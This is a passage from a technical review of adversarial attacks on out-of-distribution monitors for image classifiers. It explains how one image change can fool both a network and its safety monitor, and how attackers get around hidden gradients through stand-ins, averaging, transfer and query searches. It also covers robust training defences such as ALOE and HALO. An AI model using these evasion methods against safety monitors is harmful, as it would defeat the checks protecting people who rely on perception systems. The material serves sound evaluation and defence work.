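An attacker may not need the gradient of the monitor's own score. Galil and El-Yaniv attacked a dropout monitor by following the gradient of the ordinary softmax confidence with dropout switched off. At the larger budget, this did more damage than following the gradient of the monitor's score. They found the same with SelectiveNet, a classifier with a separate output that decides which predictions to reject. In one version, attacking that output raised the error rate among accepted predictions from 0.67% to 7.72%, while attacking the softmax confidence raised it to 8.29%. Scores that depend on the same layers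 tend to change together, so keeping one of them secret may offer little protection.

### Object detection, segmentation and vision-language models

The evidence so far comes from networks that assign one label to a whole image. There appears to be little evidence for other perception tasks, even in work from 2025 and 2026, and much of it concerns only related questions.

Ledda and colleagues tried their attacks on semantic segmentation, in which a network assigns a class to every pixel. With a budget of 2/255, minimising the variance lowered the uncertainty over most of the image but had less effect along the edges of objects. Ledda and colleagues suggest that edges stay uncertain because the network has to switch from one class to another there. A different attack, which pushed every pixel towards the background class, lowered the uncertainty everywhere, but it did so by removing the object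 from the output, which changed the prediction as well as the score. The results are two example images from PASCAL VOC, a collection of everyday photographs, with no overall figures, so they show that such attacks are possible but not how often they succeed.

*Segment Anything with Robust Uncertainty-Accuracy Correlation* (2026) uses a related search to improve a segmentation network. During training, two additional networks learn to change an image's style and slightly deform its shapes so that the uncertainty becomes a worse guide to where the errors are. The segmentation network then trains on the altered images. A test engineer would want a similar search, because changes of style and shape may be more realistic than a separate adjustment to every pixel. But this method is designed for training and doesn't measure how far an attacker could move a deployed monitor's score.

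*AdROD* (2026) tests printed-style patches that hide an object from an object detector used in driving. The defence generates several versions of the detector and uses their disagreement about whether an object is present. One attack that tried to both hide the object and reduce this disagreement was no stronger than the attack that only hid the object. The paper's explanation is that the two aims conflict. This is encouraging for this defence, but an attacker who only wanted to lower the uncertainty would not face this conflict.

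Altered images are hard for object detectors to detect even when nobody attacks the detection score. *Adversarial Attack and Disturbance Detection by Hadamard-Coded Output Representations for Object Detection* (2026) reports an AUROC of 64.2% for its best method on COCO, a large set of everyday photographs. The alterations included simple pixel noise and an attack that makes objects vanish. An attacker would often get past a monitor like this without trying to evade it.

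Fort's experiment remains the most direct evidence for vision-language models. *NegRefine* (2025) describes two newer OOD scores that also rely on CLIP's similarities between images and words. MCM applies a softmax to the image's similarities with the familiar labels and takes the largest probability. NegLabel adds a list of negative labels, which are words for things outside the familiar classes, and compares the image with both lists. Both scores are differentiable if CLIP is, so an attacker with a copy of CLIP could apply the same search to them.

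Other attacks on CLIP make it likely that this search would work. *CLIP is Strong Enough to Fight Back* (2025) describes CLIP as highly vulnerable to small adversarial changes when it classifies images. *FoCLIP* (2025) optimised images to match a chosen text and raised the similarity by 27.3% on average while preserving the images' visual quality. Neither result measures an OOD score, and a higher similarity to one label may not be enough to cross a monitor's threshold.

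*FoCLIP* also reports a weakness in its own attack. Converting the altered images to greyscale lowered their similarity by 63.2% on average, compared with 8.5% for the originals, and a detector based on this difference was up to 91% accurate. An adaptive attacker could respond by including the greyscale version in the search.

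## Can one change to the image fool the perception model and its monitor together?

Researchers have many times fooled both an image classifier and its monitor with a single change to the image, usually one too small to notice. The change has to fool both because the dangerous outcome is a wrong output with no alarm. An attacker who only suppresses the alarm gains little if the network still finds the runway in the right place.

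### One search with two goals

The attacker can combine the two goals in one objective and search for the change δ that maximises

J(δ) = L(x + δ) − λ s(x + δ),

where no pixel may change by more than ε. L is the classifier's loss, which rises as the correct class loses probability, and s is the OOD score. The weight λ sets how much a lower score counts relative to a higher loss. The search is ordinary PGD, except that it follows the gradient of J.

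If the search gives the monitor's score zero weight, the altered image avoids the alarm only by chance. If the weight is very large, the search works almost entirely on lowering the score, and the network still labels the image correctly. A fair test therefore uses several weights and counts only the images that the network gets wrong and the monitor accepts.

In a simple model, adding the second goal can weaken the attack on the classifier only slightly. Suppose the loss and the score are both linear, and their gradients are equally long and unrelated, with entries that follow a bell curve. A step along the combined gradient then achieves 1/√(1 + λ²) of the largest possible rise in the loss and λ/√(1 + λ²) of the largest possible fall in the score. At a weight of λ = 0.5, these shares are 89% and 45%. The largest possible fall for the invented runway image was 0.24, and 45% of that takes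 its score from 0.60 to 0.49, just below the alarm threshold. The attacker therefore avoids the alarm and gives up only 11% of the effect on the classifier. At a weight of 4, the shares are 24% and 97%, and the attack may well fail to change the label.

Sometimes the attacker does not need a separate loss term to fool the monitor. In *Better the Devil you Know*, Sehwag, Bhagoji and colleagues (2019) altered OOD images so that a classifier would assign them to a chosen class with high confidence. They point out that a monitor based on confidence accepts such images, so fooling the classifier in this way also fools the monitor. The detectors they tested, including ODIN, caught close to 85% of unaltered OOD images but missed up to 99.8% of the altered ones. For CIFAR-10 classifiers, they report a success rate of 81.6% against ODIN and 47.1% against a network trained to be uncertain about artificial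 OOD images.

### Ten detectors defeated in 2017

Attacks that fool a model and its detector together appeared soon after the detectors themselves. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) evaded all ten detectors they tested, which came from seven recent papers. These detectors were meant to recognise adversarial images, not OOD images in general, but several used scores similar to those of today's monitors, such as the density of training examples around an image's features. The experiments used MNIST digits and CIFAR-10 photographs.

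Carlini and Wagner considered three attackers: one who doesn't know that a detector exists, one who knows everything about it, and one who knows its design but not its parameters. Even against the attacker who didn't know about the detector, six of the ten detectors did much worse than their designers had believed, because the designers had tested them on weak attacks. One of these six had caught 99% of images from simple attacks. Against a stronger attack, the best version they could train caught 81%, and it also flagged 28% of ordinary images.

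An attacker with full knowledge can treat the detector as an extra class. If the detector's output D is positive when it flags an image, the logit of the extra class is (D + 1) times the largest ordinary logit. For example, if the largest ordinary logit is 10, the extra class has the highest logit when D is 0.2, at 12, but not when D is −0.2, at 8. An existing attack that targets a particular wrong class must then raise that class's logit above the extra class's too, so any image on which it succeeds also passes the detector.

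This attack looks for the smallest change that works, measured by the straight-line distance between the original and altered images. Against one detector on MNIST, it succeeded every time, and the average distance rose only from 2.05 to 2.31. On CIFAR-10, the increase was under 5%. An attacker without full knowledge, who trained a substitute on different data, succeeded against a similar detector 98% of the time, the same rate as against a network with no detector.

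The same construction failed at first against a detector that measures how much a network's answers vary under dropout. The detector still caught 60% of the images, so this attempt alone would have made it look fairly robust. Carlini and Wagner traced the failure to their objective. The detector's score comes from probabilities, which can vary by several orders of magnitude, so no single weight suited the whole search. They switched to a different objective and defeated this detector as well.

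Five of the ten detectors made the attack no harder, three made it slightly harder, and two helped only on simple datasets. The density detector did best on MNIST, where it raised the average distance to 3.81, enough for people to start noticing the changes. It was ineffective on CIFAR-10, where it scored 80% of the adversarial images as more normal than the originals.

### The adaptive test of TriScore

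Gursoy and Mansard ran a joint attack on their own detector, TriScore, in 2026. They used 2,000 ImageNet images for each of four classifiers, a budget of 4/255 and 40 PGD steps. They set the monitor's threshold to flag 5% of clean images. The attacker knew everything about TriScore, including its calibration, and used an approximate gradient for one part of the score. At every step, the attack scaled the gradients of the loss and the score to the same length so that λ had a similar meaning on every network.

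The table gives the percentage of images that the network misclassified and the monitor accepted.

| Network | λ = 0 (classifier only) | λ = 0.25 | λ = 0.5 | λ = 1 | λ = 2 | λ = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 77.0 | 96.0 | 95.3 | 70.7 | 26.2 | 24.2 |
| RegNet | 44.7 | 97.2 | 97.1 | 87.4 | 17.6 | 14.8 |
| ViT-B/16 | 33.2 | 82.4 | 86.5 | 80.6 | 24.7 | 20.2 |
| Swin-T | 16.3 | 98.9 | 99.3 | 97.4 | 31.0 | 21.6 |

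The attack on the classifier alone succeeded on 16% to 77% of the images, while the best joint attack succeeded on 86% to 99%. The best weights were 0.25 and 0.5, which fits the simple model, since a small share of the budget was enough to keep the monitor from raising an alarm.

At a weight of 4, the attack achieved almost nothing. The search kept the monitor from raising an alarm but changed hardly any labels. The four networks already misclassified about 24%, 15%, 20% and 19% of these images without any attack, and the figures in the last column are close to those. A tester who tried only this weight could have mistaken the result for evidence that the monitor was robust.

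The best attack changed the label of at least 99.7% of the images that the networks had originally classified correctly, so when it failed, it was nearly always because the monitor still flagged the image. The attack was least successful on ViT-B/16, where the monitor flagged about 15% of the images. That figure may overstate the network's resistance, because the attack tried only one starting point per image.

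At least 99% of the altered images also evaded detection by scores that the attack had not targeted. Gursoy and Mansard tested five such scores, including MSP, energy and GradNorm, with each threshold set to flag 5% of clean images.

### The favourable comparison

TriScore's main results look much better because the attacks were not designed to fool it. Gursoy and Mansard ran ten attacks on the classifiers and measured how well 16 detectors, including TriScore, separated the altered images from clean ones. TriScore had the highest average AUROC on all four networks.

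| Detector | ResNet-50 | RegNet | ViT-B/16 | Swin-T |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriScore | 62.1% | 72.0% | 63.1% | 65.9% |
| Best other detector | 60.4% (PRO) | 71.1% (PRO) | 62.0% (GEN) | 65.4% (GEN) |

TriScore's lead is small, and all of these figures are low for a safety monitor. With a threshold that flagged 5% of clean images, TriScore caught only 6% to 13% of the attacked ones.

This last result is hard to reconcile with the first column of the adaptive test. On Swin-T, the attack on the classifier alone left only 16.3% of images both misclassified and accepted. If it changed nearly every label, as the joint attack did, the monitor must have flagged more than 80% of the images. In the comparison with ten attacks, the monitor flagged only 6.8% on the same network. Some of those attacks search for the smallest change that alters the label, which may be harder to detect, but the monitor's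 AUROC was also only 62.9% against a PGD attack among them. Gursoy and Mansard do not discuss this discrepancy, which makes the benefit of adding the second term uncertain but doesn't weaken the finding that the joint attack succeeded on 86% to 99% of images.

They accept that finding. They state that TriScore is not robust to an attacker who knows about it, and limit their claim of robustness to attacks aimed at the classifier alone.

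### What combining several signals buys

TriScore combines energy, the Boundary-Probe and the stability of the prediction when the software mirrors or crops the image. It is based on the theory that a change to the image which preserves one of these signals will often disturb another. A rule called the gate gives the most weight to whichever signal is most unusual for that image.

Suppose the Boundary-Probe is 3 standard deviations above its normal average and the other two signals are at theirs. A plain average of the three would be 1. If each signal follows a bell curve on ordinary images, the gate gives the Boundary-Probe about 97% of the weight and the combined score is 2.9, so one strong warning is enough to raise the alarm.

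The gate helped against attacks that ignored the monitor. The mean AUROC over the four networks was 65.8% with the gate, 63.2% with the Boundary-Probe alone and 61.9% with a plain average. But AUROC measures the whole ranking, and the gate's advantage disappeared at a fixed threshold. The next table shows the share of attacked images that each signal caught when its threshold flagged 5% of clean images.

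| Network | Energy | Boundary-Probe | Stability | TriScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 7.4% | 8.8% | 13.3% | 13.2% |
| RegNet | 16.9% | 12.9% | 8.0% | 10.5% |
| ViT-B/16 | 6.8% | 8.3% | 6.3% | 6.4% |
| Swin-T | 7.8% | 10.2% | 6.0% | 6.8% |

TriScore never beat the best single signal, and on RegNet it was clearly worse. It is still useful in practice because the best signal differs between networks, and a designer may not know in advance which to choose.

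Combining several signals also matters more than using these three in particular. Gursoy and Mansard tried other trios, and the combination of GEN, MSP and a nearest-neighbour detector had a slightly higher average AUROC than TriScore (66.8% against 65.8%). That trio's worst result on any network was slightly lower (61.1% against 62.1%), and it has to store and search the features of the whole training set.

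Combining signals does little to stop an attacker who includes the combined score in the search. In the simple linear model, an attacker who gives equal weight to the loss and to three unrelated signals achieves half of the largest possible effect on each. With ten signals, the share is 30%. A designer would need 99 unrelated signals to reduce it to 10%.

Signals from one network are related because they share its layers, which makes the attacker's task easier. For ResNet-50 on clean images, the rank correlation between pairs of TriScore's signals ranged from 0.71 to 0.89. The gate may also help the attacker find a suitable change to the image, because it is differentiable and puts most of the weight on the signal that is keeping the alarm on. The gradient therefore points mostly toward lowering that signal.

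Combining signals is therefore a reasonable defence against accidents and careless attacks, but a weak one against an attacker who has the network. Changing the image can't alter a signal that doesn't come from it, such as the aircraft position that the runway system checks.

### Unrecognisable images that keep their label

The joint objective also works with the first goal reversed. In *A New Kind of Adversarial Example*, Borji (2026) changed images so heavily that people could no longer recognise them, while the classifier kept the original label at nearly 100% confidence. The search requires a minimum amount of change instead of setting a maximum. Each step lowers the loss for the original label, and if the image is still too close to the original, the software moves it further away.

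Most of the tests used a ResNet-18 classifier for CIFAR-10. At a straight-line distance of 12 from the original image, a typical pixel value has changed by about 55 of the 255 brightness levels. In a pilot study, five people recognised 85% of the clean images but only 9% of the images at this distance. The 9% comes from only 23 answers, so it is a rough estimate, but the drop is too large to be due to chance.

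The label still matches the original image, so a monitor judged only by the errors it catches would have no error to catch here. An OOD monitor should clearly flag the altered image, since it no longer looks like anything in the training data. Borji set each threshold to flag 5% of clean images. MSP and energy flagged none of the altered images, and the Mahalanobis distance flagged all of them. The Mahalanobis distance flagged only 70% of real OOD images, which were photographs of house numbers.

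Borji then added the Mahalanobis distance, multiplied by a weight λ, to the attack's objective. The attack succeeds if the classifier keeps the original label.

| Weight λ | 0 | 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack succeeds | 100% | 100% | 100% | 99% | 77% | 16% |
| Mahalanobis distance flags | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

A weight of 0.001 cut detection from 100% to zero without changing how far the images were from the originals. The weight looks tiny partly because Mahalanobis scores can run into the thousands, as they did in Fort's experiment. Multiplied by 0.001, such a score can still be as large as an ordinary classification loss. As in the TriScore test, too large a weight ruined the attack, this time because the classifier no longer predicted the original label.

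A second Mahalanobis detector, fitted to different images, also flagged nothing, so the attacker did not need the monitor's exact parameters. However, the attacker had the classifier that both detectors used.

Monitoring a second layer of the network helped only when the attacker didn't account for it. When the attack targeted only a detector on the second-to-last layer, a similar detector on an earlier layer still flagged 22% of the images. When the attack targeted both detectors, neither flagged any images, and every image kept its label.

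The evidence covers only a handful of detectors on small images, which is too little to support Borji's conclusion that feature-distance detection in general has this weakness. A nearest-neighbour detector missed all of these images even before the attack adapted to it, so its result is not evidence about adaptive attacks. The Mahalanobis distance also performed less well on a small vision transformer, where it flagged 43% of the images at this distance before the attack adapted. A weight of 0.001 again reduced this to zero.

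### A detector that only looked robust

One detector in Borji's experiments, which used a separate covariance matrix for each class instead of a shared one, flagged 100% of the adaptive images at every weight. It also flagged 77% of clean images it had not seen before, so the 100% rate does not show that it resisted the attack. Borji had set its threshold using the same images to which the detector had been fitted.

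The likely cause is overfitting. With so few images per class, each matrix can match its own images too closely and make their distances unusually small. A threshold that suits those images is then too low for any new image. When Borji reset the threshold using separate clean images, the false-alarm rate fell to 4%, and the detector flagged none of the adaptive images.

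## Does a monitor become safer when its gradient is hidden or removed?

The most successful attacks on monitors relied on full access to the network. A designer might respond by keeping the weights secret, or by building a monitor whose score has no useful gradient. Both measures make an attack harder, but the images that fool the monitor still exist, and an attacker can search for them without the gradient.

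### The case for restricting access

A roadside attacker rarely has the network's weights and may not know which network the car uses. The attacker could use trial and error, but the only visible response might be that the car slows down, which has many other possible causes. At ten images a second, a search that needed 5,000 queries would also take more than eight minutes, and the camera would have to view the same scene throughout.

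A designer can also make the monitor return only "alarm" or "no alarm". The derivative is then zero almost everywhere, so PGD has no direction to follow. Adding new random noise to every image makes the gradient change each time. Gursoy and Mansard's detector failed against an attacker who knew about it, and they suggest randomised or non-differentiable versions of its gate as future work.

Hiding the score doesn't make the monitor any worse at detection, since it still computes the score internally. Publishing a monitor's weights and scores for no reason would be careless.

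Hiding the gradient gives less protection against an attacker who can buy the product. Someone who owns the car can remove its computer and send it images for weeks. Cars with the same software have the same weights, so one successful extraction exposes all of them. Zhou and colleagues recovered differentiable versions of most of the neural networks for phones that they tried, although a car's computer may be much better protected. If the weights leak, the manufacturer can't change them as easily as a password, because a new network needs training and testing.

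### What gradient masking leaves in place

The invented runway image has an OOD score of 0.60, and the alarm sounds above 0.50. Under the linear approximation, changing every pixel value by about 1.7/255 was enough to silence the alarm.

Suppose the designer now hides the score and returns only the alarm. The gradient of this yes-or-no output is zero, so running PGD on it doesn't help an attacker. But the monitor still gives the altered image a score of 0.50, and the alarm still doesn't go off. Every other image that fooled the monitor before the score was hidden also still fools it.

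Deliberately hiding or removing a monitor's gradient is a form of gradient masking, which Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) warned about in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*. Masking can also occur by accident, when the network's response is flat around the image. In both cases, a gradient attack fails and the monitor looks robust.

Evaluators and attackers have four general ways to work around a missing gradient: using a smooth stand-in, averaging over randomness, transferring attacks from a substitute network, and searching by queries.

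### A smooth stand-in

When calculating the gradient, the evaluator can replace a step that has no useful derivative with a similar smooth function. The real monitor still scores the image at every iteration of the search, which shows whether the changes to the image are working. Athalye and colleagues called this method backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA).

Gursoy and Mansard used a version of it on the Boundary-Probe. They recalculated the length of the margin's gradient each time they scored the image, but treated that length as a constant when they computed the direction of the next step.

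For an image with a margin of 4 and a gradient of length 8, the Boundary-Probe is 1.4. Either doubling the margin or halving the gradient's length lowers it to 0. With the approximation, the search can lower it only by increasing the margin. This was enough for the joint attack on TriScore to succeed, and an exact gradient might have worked even better.

Borji tested a cruder stand-in for the gradient on JPEG compression, which rounds away fine detail. The classifier received the compressed image, but the gradient calculation treated compression as if it left the image unchanged. PGD reduced the classifier's accuracy to 11%. Borji's own attack, which makes images unrecognisable without changing the classifier's label, succeeded 99% of the time. Compression alone reduced accuracy on a set of unattacked images from 100% to 78%. Borji tested a classifier's defence, but many monitors contain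 similar rounding steps.

For a box monitor, the natural stand-in is the total distance by which neurons fall outside their intervals. For an activation-pattern monitor, the stand-in could use the values that the monitor converts to bits. An evaluator would have to test the stand-in against the actual monitor. For example, a search might reduce the total distance by moving many neurons slightly closer to their intervals, even though a single neuron far outside its interval is enough to keep the alarm on.

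An attacker can use a nearest-neighbour detector's own gradient, without a stand-in, as long as the nearest neighbour stays the same. Borji tested such a detector, as did Gursoy and Mansard, but only with attacks that didn't take it into account. Even so, its average AUROC on Gursoy and Mansard's four networks was only 55% to 59%. These tests can't show whether changes of neighbour would hinder an adaptive attacker, but they give little reason to think that a gradient that is hard to use makes the detector safe.

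### Averaging over randomness

If the monitor adds random noise, the evaluator can calculate the gradient many times and average the results. The random errors tend to cancel out, leaving the part that is the same in every run.

Suppose every derivative of the runway score is still 0.0001 in size, but each calculation adds an independent random error with a standard deviation of 0.001, ten times as large. The table shows the effect of one step at a budget of 4/255, starting from a score of 0.60.

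| Gradients averaged | Derivatives with the correct sign | Average score after the step |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 54% | 0.58 |
| 32 | 71% | 0.50 |
| 100 | 84% | 0.44 |
| 400 | 98% | 0.37 |

A single gradient is almost useless, but 32 are enough to reach the threshold. Using 32 takes the attacker more computing time, since every gradient needs its own forward and backward pass.

Randomness also makes the final score vary, so an image whose average score is just below the threshold will still trigger the alarm about half the time. The attacker has to push the average score far enough below the threshold to allow for this. Noise can also make the average score less sensitive to small changes, which would be a real improvement in robustness. An evaluator can distinguish this improvement from the effect of random variation only by attacking the average score.

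In Borji's experiments, randomly resizing and padding each image did not protect the classifier. PGD reduced its accuracy to zero, and the attack that keeps the label succeeded every time. Accuracy on unattacked images fell to 85%.

### Attacks from a substitute network

An attacker without the weights can try a transfer attack from a substitute network. How well this works depends mainly on whether the target uses the same network.

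Hiding only the monitor's formula offers almost no protection if the attacker has the network. The attacks on TriScore and on Borji's Mahalanobis detector also evaded monitors they had not targeted, but all of those monitors used the same classifier.

Changing the network makes a much larger difference. Borji altered images so that one network's label never changed, then tested them on another network.

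| Dataset | Network attacked | Network tested | Label kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | LeNet | MLP | 98% |
| MNIST | MLP | LeNet | 95% |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18 | VGG-11 | 50% |
| CIFAR-10 | VGG-11 | ResNet-18 | 23% |
| Ten ImageNet classes | ResNet-152 | VGG-16 | 10% |

With larger changes, the ImageNet figure fell to 1% and then to zero. Borji also cites work by Nie and colleagues, in which attacks of this type succeeded 80% to 99% of the time on the original ImageNet network and less than 5% of the time on other networks.

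The high MNIST figures are partly misleading, because the altered digits often stayed recognisable and the second network could recognise them too. The changes were also large, visible and designed to preserve a label, so the figures may not apply to small changes designed to prevent an alarm. Borji did not measure whether a monitor on the second network would accept the images.

Galil and El-Yaniv's experiment is closer to the attack that matters for a monitor, because it targeted the confidence score with small changes to the input. When they calculated those changes on ten other networks, the average error among accepted predictions rose about a quarter as much as it did with full access to the target network. Secrecy reduced the damage considerably, but the confidence score still became much less reliable.

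A low transfer rate also gives less protection if the attacker can try repeatedly. If each attempt had an independent 10% chance of success, 22 attempts would give a 90% chance that at least one worked. Real attempts are not independent, since attacks on some scenes may never transfer. But a low average doesn't rule out a reliable attack on a particular scene.

### Searching by queries

An attacker who can submit images to the monitor needs neither the gradient nor a substitute. If the monitor returns its score, the attacker can change part of the image, keep the change if the score falls, and undo it otherwise.

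The number of queries an attacker needs depends on how many values they can usefully change at once. In the linear runway example, testing one value at a time would take about 64,000 queries to lower the score from 0.60 to 0.50, or nearly two hours at ten images a second. If all the derivatives for one colour had the same sign within each patch of 16 by 16 pixels, the attacker could change a whole patch at once and would need only about 250 queries, or 25 seconds. A real network would probably fall between these extremes.

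An attacker can still evade a monitor that returns only the alarm, though the search is slower. The attacker can blend the rejected image with an ordinary runway image that the monitor accepts, and repeatedly halve the interval to find the blend at which the alarm starts to sound. Eight queries locate this point to within 1/256 of the distance between the two images. The score there is almost exactly at the threshold, so the alarm's response to a further small change reveals whether that change raised the score. The attacker can then use these responses to move the image closer to the rejected one while the monitor still accepts it.

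Gursoy and Mansard's comparison of ten attacks includes one of these searches, Square Attack, which changes randomly chosen squares of the image and uses no gradients. It targeted only the classifiers, but TriScore found the resulting images about as hard to detect as those from the other attacks. TriScore's AUROC against Square Attack was 62.7%, 71.5%, 66.7% and 65.2% on the four networks, each within 4 points of its average over all ten attacks.

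Querying the monitor is hard on the road, where the attacker can't submit a chosen digital image or hold the scene still. It is much easier on a workbench, so a designer who relies on the difficulty of querying has to show that an attacker can't get the monitor onto a workbench.

### When a failed attack means little

A strong standard attack can fail for reasons unrelated to robustness. Bitterwolf, Meinke and Hein (2020), in *Certifiably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data*, encountered this with digit classifiers they had trained to give low confidence on out-of-distribution images, even under attack.

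The neurons in these classifiers output zero whenever their input is negative. If every neuron in a layer outputs zero, the later layers receive the same numbers whatever the image shows, so the confidence is constant and its gradient is exactly zero. This is unlikely near ordinary digits, which the classifier has to tell apart, but most of the unusual images lay in such flat regions.

The attack could change each pixel by up to 0.3 of the brightness range, or about 77 of 255 levels. It ran 500 steps from each of five random starting points, which is thorough by the usual standards. But the random starting change was often large enough to move the image into a flat region, where the search got stuck.

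Bitterwolf and colleagues partly solved the problem by choosing better starting points. They began one search within 0.01 of the original image and another from a copy with as much added contrast as the budget allowed, because such images were more likely to have a gradient. If a step in the second search failed to raise the confidence, they undid it and halved the step size. They also started from the most successful images found on their other models.

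These transferred images exposed weaknesses that the direct attack had missed, especially in a model trained with CEDA, which teaches a classifier to be unsure about a large collection of unrelated images. Without the transferred images, this model would have looked much more robust. A model trained with a very similar method, Outlier Exposure, did not show the same effect, so the training method alone does not reliably predict masking.

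Even the improved attacks left the worst-case AUROC uncertain. When one of the digit classifiers had to reject handwritten letters, the attacks reduced its AUROC to 53.8%, but the mathematically guaranteed minimum was 3.3%, so the true worst case could be anywhere between the two.

An attack can also fail because it has the wrong objective. In *HALO*, which trains a classifier to keep its OOD scores stable under attack, Lyons Keenan, Erfani and Leckie (2025) point out that a strong attack has to suit the detector. For a confidence score such as the MSP, a missed-alarm attack should move the probabilities away from an even spread over the classes. A distance score may also depend on features that hardly affect those probabilities, and the same attack might leave these features almost unchanged. A tester who used that attack on a distance score could mistake its failure for robustness. In an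 extreme example from Borji's results, the Mahalanobis detector flagged every image until the attack's objective included the distance, and then it flagged none.

Lyons Keenan and colleagues also checked their own method for gradient masking. They tested it on images attacked against ATD, another robust detector, and tested ATD on images attacked against their method. They also adapted Square Attack, which uses only queries, to target the OOD score. Both kinds of attack were somewhat weaker than PGD with full access to the model. This is expected if the gradient is useful, because an attack with more information should do better. If Square Attack had been stronger than PGD, masking would have been a likely explanation.

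Their results also level off as the search gets longer. Under missed-alarm attacks, the average AUROC was 80.2% after 5 steps and 79.6% after both 40 and 120. This suggests that 40 steps were enough for that search, but a search stuck in a flat region would level off too. The tests without gradients are therefore more useful evidence against masking.

### Testing with the gradient, deploying without it

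Engineers can give evaluators full access and still restrict access to the deployed monitor. The evaluators need the weights, the score, the threshold and a differentiable copy of the whole monitor, including any cropping, compression or added noise. They can use the copy to find images that cause missed or false alarms, then run those images through the deployed software. If an image fools only the copy, the cause may only be rounding, and a slightly larger change to the image might fool both.

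The manufacturer can set the deployed monitor to return only the alarm, encrypt the weights, limit how fast anyone can submit images, and log unusual series of queries. These measures make attacks take more time and resources, but a safety argument should depend on them only if there is evidence of how long they would delay a realistic attacker. Results from a test that gives the attacker full access to the monitor still apply if the weights leak.

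Removing information from the score just to remove its gradient is a poor tradeoff. One of Gursoy and Mansard's two stability checks counts label changes, which gives no useful gradient. The other compares the full sets of probabilities and does give one. Over ten attacks that targeted neither measure, the count had an average AUROC of 56.6% on ResNet-50, against 65.8% for the full comparison. On Swin-T, the figures were 51.4% and 59.4%. A designer who chose the count to remove the gradient would lose some detection, and the attacker could still use stand-ins, transfer and queries.

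## Can the score be made robust to manipulation?

The score can be made partly robust. Hiding the gradient does not remove the images that fool a monitor. A defence therefore has to change the score itself so that fewer such images exist. Researchers have tried training the network on attacked images, smoothing the score over noisy copies of the image, and proving a limit on how far the score can move. Training on attacked images has given the best measured results on small images, but it protects much less well on harder datasets. The proofs hold for every attack up to a chosen size, but on difficult tasks the limits they give are often too weak to be useful.

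### Training on attacked images

Most of these methods build on Outlier Exposure, which trains the network to give every class the same probability on outliers, a large collection of unrelated pictures. The trained network recognises unaltered OOD images well but has no protection against an attacker.

ACET, introduced in 2019, trains on the worst version of each outlier instead. PGD first searches within the budget for the change that makes the network most confident about the outlier. The training step then adjusts the weights to lower the confidence on the altered picture, and the next search has to beat the improved network. Training minimises

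classification loss on ordinary images + λ × highest outlier loss within the budget,

where the outlier loss grows as the probabilities move away from an even split. ATOM (2021) adds an extra class for unusual images, uses the probability of that class as the OOD score, and attacks some of the outliers during training. Neither method attacks the ordinary images, so neither prepares the network for a false-alarm attack.

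*Robust Out-of-distribution Detection for Neural Networks* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2020; not the team that designed PRO) filled this gap with ALOE, which attacks both ordinary images and outliers. The table gives AUROC values for the paper's CIFAR-10 classifiers, averaged over six OOD datasets. In the last column, the attack changes both the ordinary and the OOD test images by up to 1/255.

| Training | No attack | Both attacked |
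|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 91.6% | 10.3% |
| Outlier Exposure | 98.5% | 25.1% |
| Attacked ordinary images, no outliers | 87.2% | 66.7% |
| Attacked ordinary images, unaltered outliers | 97.8% | 78.4% |
| ALOE | 98.3% | 91.3% |

ALOE lost almost no performance on unaltered images. It was tested against a mild attack, which took ten steps and could change each pixel by at most one brightness level, but this still raised its FPR95 from 5% to 54%. On CIFAR-100, its AUROC under attack was only 61.2%.

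A stable OOD score also won't reveal attacks on the classifier. When Chen and colleagues altered CIFAR-10 images so that the classifier would mislabel them, ALOE flagged 8.9% of them, not much more than the 5% of ordinary images its threshold is set to flag. They consider this correct, because a slightly altered photograph of a dog is still in-distribution. But a system that needs to catch wrong labels must have another way to detect them.

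### HALO

ALOE demands the right output directly on the attacked image. HALO splits this into two demands, that the output be right on the unaltered image and that it change little under attack. Lyons Keenan and colleagues took the idea from TRADES, a method for training robust classifiers. For an outlier, the loss is

distance from an even split + β × largest D(x, x + δ) within the budget,

where D is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how much one set of probabilities differs from another. If an attack changes the probabilities from (0.9, 0.1) to (0.85, 0.15), the divergence is 0.01. If it changes them to (0.6, 0.4), the divergence is 0.23. For an ordinary image, the usual classification loss replaces the distance from an even split. A larger β makes the output more stable under attack, usually at the expense of performance on unaltered images.

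The divergence is stricter than the monitor needs. A change from (0.9, 0.1) to (0.1, 0.9) leaves the MSP unchanged, but HALO penalises it heavily, which is reasonable because the label has changed.

HALO adds one more term for ordinary images, because robust training tends to push the boundaries between classes further from the training images than the budget requires, which lowers accuracy. The extra term trains the network on images with the attack's change doubled, using the label that an ordinary network gives to the same image with the original change. The network can then ignore changes within the budget and still respond to larger ones.

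Lyons Keenan and colleagues trained small networks on points in a plane to show why training needs attacked versions of both ordinary images and outliers. Two square regions held the ordinary classes and two held the outliers, far enough apart that a perfect defence was possible. A network trained on attacked ordinary points still accepted some attacked outliers, and one trained on attacked outliers still failed on ordinary points. Only the network trained on both made no errors.

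They then compared seven methods on CIFAR-10, using the same network design, a budget of 8/255 and 40 attack steps. The figures below are AUROC averages over six OOD datasets. OSAD adds layers that filter noise out of the features, and ATD trains a separate network to score the features of a robust classifier.

| Method | No attack | Missed-alarm attack | False-alarm attack | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
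| Outlier Exposure | 96.6% | 1.0% | 3.0% | 0.0% |
| ATOM | 96.7% | 64.6% | 9.5% | 0.5% |
| TRADES | 72.0% | 60.5% | 57.6% | 46.1% |
| ALOE | 76.5% | 59.0% | 53.1% | 35.9% |
| OSAD | 79.1% | 62.2% | 57.2% | 39.6% |
| ATD | 88.0% | 72.3% | 66.1% | 48.9% |
| HALO | 91.1% | 79.6% | 77.8% | 61.8% |

As its training suggests, ATOM has some resistance to missed-alarm attacks but almost none to false-alarm attacks. ALOE does far worse here than in its own tests, even without an attack. The budget is eight times as large in both training and testing, but the network and the outliers also differ, so it may not explain the whole drop.

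HALO's AUROC is about 5 points lower than Outlier Exposure's on unaltered images but more than 70 points higher under either attack. HALO's lead over ATD would be larger without MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits on which ATD's AUROC is above 95% in every column. Lyons Keenan and colleagues suspect that ATD is overfitting to this simple dataset. On the other five datasets, ATD averages 66.9% under missed-alarm attacks and HALO averages 77.7%.

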